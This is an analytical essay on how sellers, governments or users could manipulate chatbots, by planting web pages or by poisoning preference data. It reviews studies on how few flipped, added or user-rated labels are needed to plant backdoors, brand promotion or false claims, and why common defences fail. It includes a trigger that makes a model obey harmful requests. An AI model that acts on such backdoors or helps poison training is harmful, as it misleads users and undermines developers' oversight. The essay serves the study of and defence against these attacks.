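Germain chose an easy subject because no honest page about hot-dog-eating journalists existed to contradict his, whereas a seller faces real competitors. Even so, a researcher who invented a brand of deodorant got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products, according to Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026). Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes another study, in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' attempts on other topics mostly failed. The method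 is unreliable, but someone who tries it and fails loses little.

China's state television gave a more commercial demonstration in March 2026. At the broadcaster's request, an industry insider used software bought openly online to invent a smartwatch called the Apollo-9 and reviews from fictional customers. China Media Project (2026) reports that a popular chatbot soon recommended the watch, and several did three days later. Caixin Global puts the number of fake articles at just over ten.

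Caixin Global reports that shaping chatbots' answers about a listed company costs roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a quarter. Providers promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI model about the company's earnings will see the client's version. Another provider claimed it could get a product into the top three recommendations on almost any AI platform, and said it had served more than 200 clients in a year, according to CGTN. These are sales claims, and buyers may be wasting their money, but the fact that companies are paying is still evidence that they have a motive to influence what chatbots say.

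In the invented example, false ratings earned the headphone seller $1,000 on average. Suppose the $50,000 gain would come within one quarter and the seller could buy a web campaign for $7,000 instead. Leaving penalties aside, the campaign would earn more than the ratings if its chance of working were above 16%. At 20%, it would earn an average of $3,000.

The seller could also do both, but each method reduces the value of the other. If the web campaign has a 20% chance of success, the ratings matter only in the 80% of cases where it fails. They add 4 percentage points to the overall chance, which is worth $2,000 and leaves a profit of $500. If the campaign has a 50% chance, the ratings add only 2.5 points, worth $1,250, and the seller loses $250 on them. A cheap and effective alternative can therefore remove the motive for false feedback, even for unscrupulous people with plenty of money.

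Sellers are also getting a legal alternative to false feedback. The Conversation's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) describes how paid promotion is arriving in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Buying an advertisement doesn't in itself risk a penalty, and the advertiser can normally find out how many people saw and clicked on it.

### What false feedback might offer instead

False feedback might last longer than a planted web page. According to the blogger aritang, chatbots began to identify the Apollo-9 correctly as an invention once journalists had exposed it, because the news coverage outnumbered the fake reviews. Similarly, a reader of Schneier's blog reported within weeks that the chatbot Grok was describing Germain's hot dog article as a deliberate fake. These corrections applied only to particular lies. The day after the Chinese broadcast, someone used the same method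 with a different invented product, and it worked again.

A developer can also stop its chatbot from reading a website as soon as it discovers a problem, but it can't do this with something the model has already learned. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, draws this distinction for propaganda in pretraining text, which a developer can fully remove only by training the model again at great expense. False ratings would be somewhat easier to remove, because preference training comes after pretraining and a developer can repeat it without repeating the pretraining.

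But planted text can last just as long, and the manipulator doesn't need to rate anything. DFRLab researchers gave a 2024 model from Meta the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word, which shows that it had memorised the text, though not that a chatbot built on it would present the claim as true. A public web archive that many developers use for training had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023.

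Getting text into a model depends partly on luck. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from one site in another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but couldn't get Meta's model to reproduce any of them. Many pages from a pro-Chinese network were empty in the archive because the archiving program couldn't run the code that displayed their text. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier, but each monthly release covers roughly two billion pages. A government that wanted a lasting effect would have to compare these uncertain odds with the equally uncertain odds that false ratings would work.

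A lasting effect is also worth less when success is unlikely, and the headphone seller's ratings would fail 95% of the time. If successful ratings influenced the chatbot for a whole year, success would be worth $200,000 instead of $50,000, and the expected profit would rise from $1,000 to $8,500. But a web campaign renewed every quarter would still earn more if its chance of working were above about 18%, compared with 16% before. A seller may not want a permanent effect anyway, since next year's headphones will have a different name.

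A clearer advantage of false feedback is that it could reach more people. The hidden instructions that Microsoft found affect only people who click on the button, and they can delete the instruction from the assistant's memory. A web page works only when the chatbot searches for the subject and finds the page. A change in the model's learned preferences could affect everyone who asks a relevant question, even if the chatbot doesn't search.

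Learned preferences may also influence what a chatbot searches for. In *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, Mohanadasan (2026) examined 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT sometimes put brand names into its search queries before it had opened any page. A seller who relies on web pages may miss out because the chatbot never searches for the brand. The sample is small, and the brand names may come from pretraining text instead of ratings. Still, the finding gives sellers a reason to care about what a model has learned as well as what it can find.

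False ratings would also be harder for outsiders to discover than Parscale's websites, which reporters could read and count. This would matter most to a government or a well-known company, because a scandal would badly damage its reputation.

Unlike false ratings, a web page can introduce a claim or product that the model has never encountered, as Germain and the inventor of the Apollo-9 showed. Someone who only rates answers can't do that, because they can't reward a mention of the product until the chatbot brings it up or they do so themselves. Ratings could change how favourably the model treats brands and governments it has already encountered, so false feedback suits established companies and states better than an unknown seller looking for a first customer.

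False feedback could become more attractive if web manipulation became harder. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results, although *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why this is difficult to enforce at the source. Caixin Global reports that Tencent, in China, has added several layers of filtering to its chatbot Yuanbao. Microsoft reports that some of the memory attacks it had seen no longer work on its Copilot assistant. If measures like these succeed, many sellers will probably buy advertisements instead. Governments that want to hide their involvement, firms that want to smear a rival and sellers of products that advertising platforms refuse would have fewer alternatives, and so more reason to try false ratings.

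## How far a few corrupted labels move a model

Supplying false feedback is worthwhile only if one person or a small group can produce enough of it to change the model. Suppose a preference dataset contains 10,000 comparisons, 100 of which are between answers A and B, and raters preferred A in 70 of those. An attacker who changes 21 of those 70 labels to B, or 0.21% of the dataset, leaves A with 49 wins and B with 51, so the best-fitting scores now put B slightly ahead.

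The same 21 flips would work in a dataset of a million comparisons, where they would make up 0.0021% of the labels, as long as only 100 of the comparisons were between A and B. But an attacker who flipped labels at random would have to flip half of the whole dataset to bring B level with A. The poisoning rate therefore means little unless we also know which labels the attacker chose.

Honest comparisons with other answers make it harder to push A below B. Suppose raters also compared both answers with a third, C, 100 times each. A beat C by 70 to 30, and B and C won 50 each. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by their total wins, so A starts with 140 and B with 80. Each flip takes a win from A and gives it to B. After 21 flips A still leads by 119 to 101, and the attacker needs 31 to put B ahead. A neural reward model also learns from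 labels on answers that resemble A or B, so honest labels on similar answers can protect A's score and false ones can help lower it.

### Ninety labels against a reward model

Wu and colleagues tested how few flipped labels an attacker needs to promote or demote one target, such as an answer or a product, in language, shopping and simulated control. In the main experiments, the attacker can see the entire dataset, including everyone else's labels, but doesn't know the random values from which the reward model's training starts. The researchers measured success by how often the target outscored other items. They made the task difficult by having the attacker promote the item that an honestly trained model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest.

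The researchers tried two families of attack. One estimates how much each label influences the target's final score and flips the most influential labels. This requires long calculations, and the researchers couldn't run it on a language model. The other flips comparisons that involve items similar to the target. It is much simpler and often worked as well or better, which worries the researchers because an ordinary rater could follow such a rule without knowing anything about the model.

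The language test used about 30,000 comparisons, each recording which of two answers was less harmful, to train a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave the attacker a 100% success rate in both promotion and demotion. The reward model's accuracy on other comparisons hardly changed.

The dataset made this easier. It draws on a fairly small set of prompts and answers, so the same answer appears in many comparisons, which Wu and colleagues call a key reason for the result. An attacker who flips every comparison containing the target leaves no uncorrupted labels for it. Chatbots normally write a new answer to each request, so feedback from live use would contain few exact repeats, though it might contain many near repeats. The researchers repeated the other experiments five times but ran the language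 experiment only once because of the computing it required, so we can't tell how much its success rate would vary.

They then used poisoned reward models to train a language model by RLHF. This time the target was a randomly chosen answer, which the language model picked less than 1% of the time without an attack. It picked the target 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3%, and 99% with 5%. The false preference therefore survived the whole training procedure. But the experiment only tested whether a model could be made to give one particular answer. A headphone seller would need the model to favour a brand across thousands of differently worded requests.

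### Shopping and simulated control

For the shopping test, Wu and colleagues turned Amazon customers' ratings of home and kitchen products into 5,000 comparisons, keeping 500 for testing. The reward model read the text of two reviews and predicted which had come with the higher rating. Flipping 1% of the training labels, or 45, gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and flipping 5%, or 225, gave 100%. It took twice as many flips to get the same result with a simpler reward model, which could only add up weighted features of the text. The experiment is better evidence about reward models than about Amazon's recommender, which learns from far more than the wording of reviews.

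The control tests used three simulated bodies and three Atari video games. For each body, the researchers labelled 1,250 pairs of movements using the simulator's scores instead of human judgments, marking the higher-scoring movement as preferred. With Hopper, a one-legged figure, promotion succeeded more than 60% of the time when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, and about 90% of the time at 10%. With a two-legged walker and a robot arm, it succeeded only just over half the time, even at 10%. The best attacks on the Atari games succeeded nearly 50% of the time with 5% of the labels poisoned.

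Demotion was somewhat easier for the simulated bodies. In Hopper, it succeeded almost every time with 1% of the labels flipped, or 12 to 13 labels. The attacks still worked fairly well in these control tasks when the attacker could see only part of the dataset. These results show that methods from RLHF have the same weakness outside language, but a simulated hopping figure is very different from a car with separate safety rules.

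### Four defences

Wu and colleagues also tried four existing defences, all developed for other kinds of poisoning. A spectral defence removes examples with statistically unusual features. Meta-Sift tries to find a clean subset of the data to train on. A loss-based defence trains a model once, discards the examples it fits worst, and trains again. ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it, which limits the influence of any one label.

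None of the four defenses protected the language reward model. Meta-Sift was too slow to run at that scale, and the other three made no significant difference even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. ALIBI did better in the shopping test. With 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. It also helped with Hopper, the walker and the Atari games, but not with the robot arm.

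The researchers set the loss-based defence to remove one and a half times as many examples as the attacker had flipped, though a real developer wouldn't know how many had been flipped. Even so, the defence did little in most tests. A flipped label fits the model badly only if enough honest labels contradict it. If an attacker has flipped most of the comparisons around a target, the model learns the false preference, and the remaining honest labels fit badly instead. A loss-based filter could then remove those honest labels.

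### From the reward model to the chatbot

A corrupted reward model doesn't guarantee a corrupted chatbot. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a secret trigger. The trigger would make the chatbot comply with any harmful request. The simulated attacker was a rater who could write prompts as well as choose between answers.

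The reward model was easy to corrupt. Normally it gave the safer of two answers the higher score 75% of the time. After the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons), the rate fell to 44% for requests with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary requests held up even when the attacker poisoned 10%, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would not have noticed the attack.

Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took about ten times as much mislabeled data. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data, or about 2,100 comparisons. The attacker can't supply or label the answers that the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning, so the chatbot must produce something harmful in response to the trigger before the corrupted scores can encourage it. The 5% figure assumes that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts during reinforcement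 learning. Rando and Tramèr found that less mislabeled data was enough if training ran longer or the attacker aimed at a single harmful topic.

*Best-of-Venom* shows how much depends on what the chatbot already produces. The researchers trained a model with 11 billion parameters by having it write 32 answers to each prompt, choosing the answer that a poisoned reward model scored highest, and training it to imitate that answer. They did this three times. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers mention a certain brand and that the reward model always picks one that does if it can. The chance that at least one answer in 32 mentions the brand is

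1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

so about 81% of the examples in the next round of training will mention it. If the model mentions the brand only once in 1,000 answers, the chance is about 3%, and the attack makes a much slower start.

The attacker in this study avoided the slow start by also poisoning the earlier imitation stage. The attack succeeded every time more than 5.3% of the model's answers mentioned the target with the intended sentiment before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, the chosen answers seldom mentioned the target unless most of the candidates did. This suggests that developers can partly defend themselves by taking the data for the two stages from separate sources, because an attacker would then have to corrupt both.

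Attacking DPO, which skips the reward model, may take less poisoned data. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could plant a harmful backdoor through DPO if the attacker picked the most influential comparisons. The paper contrasts this with at least 4% for RLHF. Part of the difference comes from how the attacker selected the data, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO.

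More recent results for DPO are less alarming. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the training pairs to make two models express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the hostile answers in those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts.

### Narrow and broad aims

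The attacker in *RLHFPoison* wants longer answers to everything, so the false preference has to affect the whole range of requests. Poisoning 5% of the study's roughly 330,000 comparisons means flipping about 16,500 labels, while Wu and colleagues needed about 90 flips to promote one answer.

The attack, called RankPoison, selects comparisons in which raters preferred the shorter answer. It excludes those where flipping the label would noticeably weaken the model's safety training, and prioritises flipping those with the biggest difference in length. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73.1% of the test prompts, and the average answer length rose from 63 tokens to 86. When the researchers instead flipped a random selection of comparisons in which raters preferred the shorter answer, the resulting model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 57.1% of the prompts.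 Two models that differed only by chance would each give the longer answer about half the time, so the random flips had a fairly weak effect.

Careful selection also made the attack harder to notice in a safety check. An automatic classifier flagged 7.4% of the clean model's answers as harmful, compared with 9.9% after RankPoison and 13.7% after the random flips. The researchers then tried filtering out the 5% of examples that fitted worst. This weakened the attack, reducing the share of longer answers from 73.1% to 65.3%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%.

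Some broad changes are easier to produce because they follow a simple pattern. When the researchers flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, their frequency in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. A reward model can learn to favour punctuation regardless of the request. A preference for one brand of headphones over a similar brand is harder to learn, because the model also has to learn when headphones are relevant.

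*Best-of-Venom* tested 24 attacks, which sought favourable or unfavourable mentions of six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, on two datasets. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to the larger dataset, equal to 1% of its original size, and 2,000 to the smaller one, equal to 4.6%. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions became more common during training and appeared in at least 10% of answers at the end. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded.

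Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, the model ended up praising the target for at least 95% of test prompts. None of the unfavourable cases came close to that, and in five of them the wanted criticism appeared in 3% of answers or fewer. This makes it harder for a firm to smear a rival. But the firm could also profit if the chatbot stopped recommending the rival, and false labels might achieve that without teaching the chatbot to criticise the rival.

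The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to spot. Users would soon notice a chatbot that praised Coca Cola in answers about tax or bicycle repair, and the researchers acknowledge that their attack could be too aggressive. They suggest an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts, but didn't test this.

### Why one model resists and another doesn't

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) gave the same poisoned training to 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they altered 3% of a public preference dataset so that DPO would teach the models to mention a chosen name whenever a request ended with a short, ordinary question. They rewrote the winning answers to include the name, which a rater who only chooses between answers couldn't do.

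The table gives results for six of the models. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in the share of answers that mentioned the name when the trigger was present.

| Model | Parameters | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 7 billion | 4 | 96 | 95 | 72 |
| Llama-2-13b | 13 billion | 11 | 2 | 25 | 10 |
| Yi-1.5-9b | 9 billion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 7 billion | 4 | 2 | 78 | 41 |
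| Qwen-2.5-14b | 14 billion | 77 | 84 | 72 | 80 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 32 billion | 66 | 77 | 54 | 19 |

Larger models were not reliably less vulnerable. The larger Llama-2 model was much less vulnerable than the smaller one, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model was far more vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter version. Results could also vary widely by company name within a single model. The attack added Starbucks to nearly all of Llama-2-7b's answers but Tesla to hardly any. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training data, design and training methods explain the variation between models, but they didn't isolate a cause.

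Developers therefore can't assume that a model is safe just because a similar one resisted. A seller with only one chance can't count on success either, because corrupting 3% of a dataset could work almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on a model they can't inspect and a brand name they can't change. Researchers can test four names and report the best result, but Tesla would care only about its own.

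Without the trigger phrase, most of the models behaved almost exactly like clean ones. That would help someone keep a backdoor secret, but an advertiser needs the effect to appear in ordinary customers' requests. The phrase in this experiment was common enough that some customers might type it by chance. A rarer phrase would hide the attack better, but fewer customers would type it, so the advertiser would sell fewer cars.

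### How the number of labels grows with the dataset

The experiments can't show whether an attacker must corrupt more labels as datasets grow. Three theoretical papers address parts of this question, but they use simplified models in which preferences depend on weighted sums of features.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that in such a model, flipping one label during DPO always adds the same push to the training, whatever the model has learned so far. To reach a chosen target, the attacker needs a set of flips whose pushes add up to cancel the honest data's pull away from that target. This gives a minimum:

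number of flips ≥ (pull − tolerance) / 2β

The pull measures how strongly the honest data move the model away from the target, and the tolerance is how far from the target the attacker would accept the model ending up. β is a DPO setting that determines, among other things, how strong each push is.

Whether so few flips are enough depends on the directions of their pushes. If 100 flips each give a push of size 1, the total is 100 when all the pushes are in the same direction, but only √100, or 10, when they are all at right angles to each other. Similar comparisons push in similar directions, so each false label has more effect in a repetitive dataset. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of their result with 90 labels. The paper also derives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach its target. A developer could in principle use these to certify a dataset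 as safe against a small attack.

Finding the smallest set of flips is a hard computational problem, and the paper's tests were small. In one, the researchers planted a pattern of seven flips among 50 real comparisons, and both their methods recovered all seven. In another, they used 401 comparisons with ten planted flips. They built these cases so that a solution existed, so the tests show that the methods can find an effective attack but don't measure how often one is available.

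Attackers can also add new comparisons. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analysed this for both RLHF and DPO in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the training and can construct any pair of answers, and calculated how many additions would certainly be enough to bring the model close to the attacker's target. For both methods, this number grows roughly in proportion to the honest data, so the share of false entries stays about the same. If the honest data already favour the target, the attacker may need no additions.

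They also derived a minimum for DPO. Leaving out some rounding, it is

additions ≥ (λ / 0.278) × (distance − tolerance)² − existing comparisons

The distance is how far the target lies from the model's starting point, and λ sets how strongly training holds the model to that point. With λ at 1 and a distance that exceeds the tolerance by 10, an attacker must add at least 260 comparisons if 100 already exist. If 1,000 exist, the formula gives a negative number, so a developer can't use it to prove that the dataset is safe. The negative number doesn't prove that a large dataset is easy to poison.

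Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. Their theory covers an attacker who wants to determine the model's behaviour as a whole. The experiments in which DPO needed only 0.5% poison tested a backdoor that left ordinary behaviour alone, so the two results don't contradict each other. A company that chose DPO to protect itself from one attack might be no safer from the other.

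A large dataset can help an attacker get the same effect from fewer flipped labels. When it contains many more comparisons than the reward model has features, different sets of labels can produce almost the same reward model, and an attacker can choose the set that needs the fewest changes. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* uses this to reduce the number of flips in an existing attack. Applied to RankPoison with 5% of the labels flipped, the method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. It produced no reduction on a dataset of fewer than 4,000.

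At best, this lowers the poisoning rate from 5% to about 3.5%. The trimmed attack was also sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, the smallest of the three models gave answers that were 55% longer than normal after the original attack and 27% longer after the trimmed one. An attacker needs the full dataset and a good idea of how the reward model represents answers to achieve this modest reduction.

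### What the attacker has to see

Most of the low figures depend on an attacker who can look through everyone's labels and change the ones that most help the attack, which a hired rater can't do.

In the opening example, the attacker needed to change the labels on 21 of the 70 comparisons that A had won. A rater who handles a random 1% of the dataset would expect to see fewer than one of those 70, and would have to handle about 30% to see 21. The attack would still change only 0.21% of the labels, so the poisoning rate understates the access it requires. Corrupting labels on similar comparisons could make up some of the difference, as could being assigned more comparisons on the relevant subject.

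The trigger attacks need less knowledge. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning the most harmful conversations corrupted the reward model hardly more than poisoning random ones. No honest rater had used the secret trigger, so no honest labels contradicted the false ones. But the attacker had to write the trigger into the prompts. A rater who can only choose between two answers can't do that, and also lacks the overview of the dataset that made RankPoison effective.

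Most of these experiments are also old for the field. The best-known ones date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Their datasets were public and fixed, and the reward came entirely from preference data. Leading chatbots now also learn from other signals, which could outweigh a false preference except where two answers are nearly tied.

The researchers mostly tried to reverse a ranking, plant a backdoor or make a name appear in as many answers as possible. A seller may not need so large a change. If A beats B in 70 of every 100 comparisons, reversing the ranking takes 21 flipped labels, but cutting A's wins to 65 takes only five. If a shift that small made a popular chatbot recommend the seller's headphones slightly more often, it could be worth a lot of money.

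## What an ordinary user's ratings can do

Most of the simulated attackers in these experiments could read the whole dataset and reverse other people's choices, and some could also write the answers. Someone with only a chat window and rating buttons can do none of this. They can only choose what to ask and how to rate the answers the model writes.

Users also add ratings rather than change existing ones, so they need more ratings to reverse a result than an attacker who can flip labels. In the earlier example, where raters preferred A to B in 70 of 100 comparisons, an attacker could put B ahead by flipping 21 labels. A user would need to add 41 comparisons favoring B, which would put it ahead by 71 to 70.

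A user has some control over a chatbot's answer because they choose the question. A chatbot will make many false statements if asked to, for example in a story or a game. The user's thumbs-up for such a statement matters if it changes what the model tells people who later ask a serious question.

### Ratings for an invented animal

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who tries to manipulate a model through ratings. The user wrote requests that made the model sometimes give a true statement and sometimes a false one, then rated the false ones up and the true ones down. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback from a public dataset, trained a model on the mixture with KTO, and then asked it plain questions. Most of the experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. A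 person who gave one rating a minute could produce 200 in under three and a half hours.

The researchers assembled the conversations and ratings themselves rather than collecting them through a live chatbot. In a separate check of whether models would comply with the requests, Zephyr produced the false statement 68% of the time and GPT-5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, did so 43% of the time. A more capable chatbot therefore wouldn't necessarily refuse, although the researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the ratings and can't say how that would have changed it.

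One false claim concerned an invented African animal called a wag. Given a choice between a statement that treated the wag as real and one that didn't, Zephyr picked the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 65% afterwards. A simpler version of the attack raised the rate to 51%. Random choice would give 50%, so the simpler version left the model with almost no preference between the two statements, and even 65% is a fairly weak preference for the false one.

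The attack worked better with false financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 index of American shares. Zephyr's agreement with these claims rose from 34% to about 81%. Hillel and colleagues attribute the high starting figure to small models' tendency to invent financial information, and argue that it makes their result conservative. It could also have made the attack easier, since the model already tended to accept such claims.

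The open-ended tests are closer to real use, since people seldom ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, and their results were much more mixed. In one test, the simulated user rewarded code that skipped checking a web server's identity, a flaw that can let someone intercept private data. After training on the usual 2,000 examples, 60% of the model's solutions had this flaw. But the invented animal and the false news barely appeared in open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model still answered much as it had before. When the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 examples, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. They expect more false ratings to raise this share, but few developers would overlook a dataset in which half the feedback was false.

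The user's limited control explains much of this weakness. When the researchers wrote the training examples themselves, pairing a plain question with the false answer and a good rating, 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the model give the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. KTO can therefore teach a model false facts quite easily, but what the model learned from the user's artificial requests mostly failed to carry over to ordinary ones.

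Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack worked better because the model already knew both ways of writing the code, so the ratings only had to make one of them more likely, whereas teaching it that a wag exists meant overriding what it had learned. If they are right, ratings would help an established headphone brand more than a new one, though they didn't test product recommendations.

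The training method also made a large difference. When the researchers used DPO on the data about the invented animal, the attack produced the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. They call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below the 65% seen with KTO. The lower rates offer limited reassurance to developers who want to learn from thumbs ratings, which suit KTO better.

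None of the attacks noticeably reduced the model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only for a loss of capability would have released the new version.

### Whether the number or the share matters

In the standard experiments, false ratings made up 10% of the training data, a share no single user of a popular chatbot could reach. Hillel and colleagues therefore varied the amounts of false and honest feedback separately. With 100 false ratings about financial news among 10,000 honest examples (about 1% of the data), the model still picked the false claim in 73% of multiple-choice questions. They concluded that whether the manipulation succeeds depends mainly on the number of false ratings, not their share.

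Adding thousands of honest ratings can make false ones a smaller part of the data without cancelling their effect. This may be because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most of the honest feedback has nothing to do with the false claim. For example, a thumbs-up for a good soup recipe neither supports nor contradicts a story about the stock market.

A much larger study found the same pattern in the text that models learn from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. Planting 100 documents didn't work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as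 much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on example answers. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

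This is only indirect evidence about ratings. The simulated attacker wrote the poisoned text, which a user can't do, and the triggers were phrases that honest text would hardly ever contain. The behaviours were simple, and the researchers don't know whether more complicated ones would take more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

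False entries have the most effect when no honest users are rating the same subject, as with the answers about wags. When honest users do rate it, a growing user base protects the model. Suppose the 100 comparisons between A and B became 1,000, and people still preferred A 70% of the time. A user who could only add comparisons would then need 401 to put B ahead, instead of 41.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) describes an older simulation in which all contributors labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a system learned from their labels. With only honest contributors, the system made errors 4% of the time. When half the contributors were trolls who labelled messages wrongly, the error rate rose to 31%. That is serious damage, but the system was still right most of the time.

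A seller of headphones would face a moderate amount of honest feedback. Plenty of people ask chatbots about headphones, but few will rate an answer that compares two particular models. Honest feedback would be scarcest for expensive specialist products, such as software for large companies, where an extra sale is also worth the most.

If a developer trains on a random sample of fixed size, a manipulator's influence depends on their share of all the ratings submitted. Suppose the developer picks 100,000 rated conversations out of 10 million. Each has a 1% chance of selection, so a manipulator who wants 100 false ratings in the training data has to submit about 10,000. At one a minute, that takes about 167 hours, compared with less than two hours if the developer used every rating. If the total rises to 20 million and the sample stays the same size, the manipulator has to submit about 20,000.

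### Influence without any ratings

Users may be able to influence a model even if they never rate an answer. Users supplied the prompts for the last stage of InstructGPT's training, so they had some control over which answers the reward model scored.

In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary users could poison a model's training by supplying only prompts. Earlier studies of poisoned human feedback had generally assumed the attacker was one of the people labelling the data. The researchers chose prompts that all mentioned the same political figure and tended to draw out toxic answers that a reward model still scored highly. Training on those answers made the model more toxic whenever the name came up.

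Chen and colleagues used 4,000 training prompts, so poisoning 1% of them meant changing 40. In the most effective attack on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, answers had an average toxicity score of 0.078 when the prompt didn't contain the name and 0.254 when it did, which is about 227% higher. A simpler method with the same number of prompts produced an increase of 26.5%.

The attack depended on errors in the reward models, which were small public programs for detecting hate speech, toxic comments or negative sentiment. A leading developer's reward model would probably be harder to exploit, and no developer with a popular chatbot trains on only 4,000 prompts. Still, the study was an early demonstration that removing the rating buttons wouldn't entirely stop users from influencing training.

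### What Meta did with its users' hearts

The effect of false ratings on a commercial assistant depends on what the company does with them, and companies seldom explain this. Meta is an exception. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Meta researchers with the heart that users can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used that model to train a chatbot with 70 billion parameters.

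When feedback is scarce, each person who provides it has more influence. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. To give the reward model enough to learn from, the researchers built a dataset of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, or 100,000. Collecting that many hearts at the normal rate would take about 100 million messages. A hundred messages with fake hearts would make up 0.0001% of that total, but 0.01% of the training examples if they were all included.

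The researchers acknowledge that user feedback is occasionally adversarial. They tried removing examples that might teach the chatbot to be unsafe, but this helped only slightly, so they did no major filtering of the reward model's data and kept the adversarial examples. They relied instead on a separate reward model for safety and used a third to score helpfulness. This would help against a user who rewarded dangerous advice, but it would offer little protection against one who rewarded praise for a particular brand of headphones, because such praise is neither unsafe nor obviously unhelpful.

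In a live test, Han and colleagues gave the three versions of the chatbot at least a million prompts each. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Hearts increased by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16% respectively. The version with the largest weight also started saying goodbye at odd moments, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

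In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and that was enough to produce a visible habit of saying it. A manipulator wouldn't need many fake hearts to create the same ratio for a brand. Suppose Meta AI mentions a brand in 100,000 messages and honest users give 100 of them a heart. Another 100 from a manipulator would double the rate. But the reward model would have far fewer examples to learn from. If "bye" was about as common in the training period as in the test, it appeared in roughly 1,400 of the 100,000 messages with hearts in the training data, compared with at most 200 for the brand. "Bye" is also easy to learn because it can come up in a conversation about anything.

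Meta's method differs from KTO in another way that makes it harder to plant facts. KTO trains the chatbot on the rated answer itself, so the words about the wag become part of its training data. Meta used the rated answers only to train the reward model. The chatbot then wrote four new answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one that scored best. As in *Best-of-Venom*, the reward model could favour only what the chatbot already wrote, so no number of hearts could reinforce a claim that the chatbot never made on its own.

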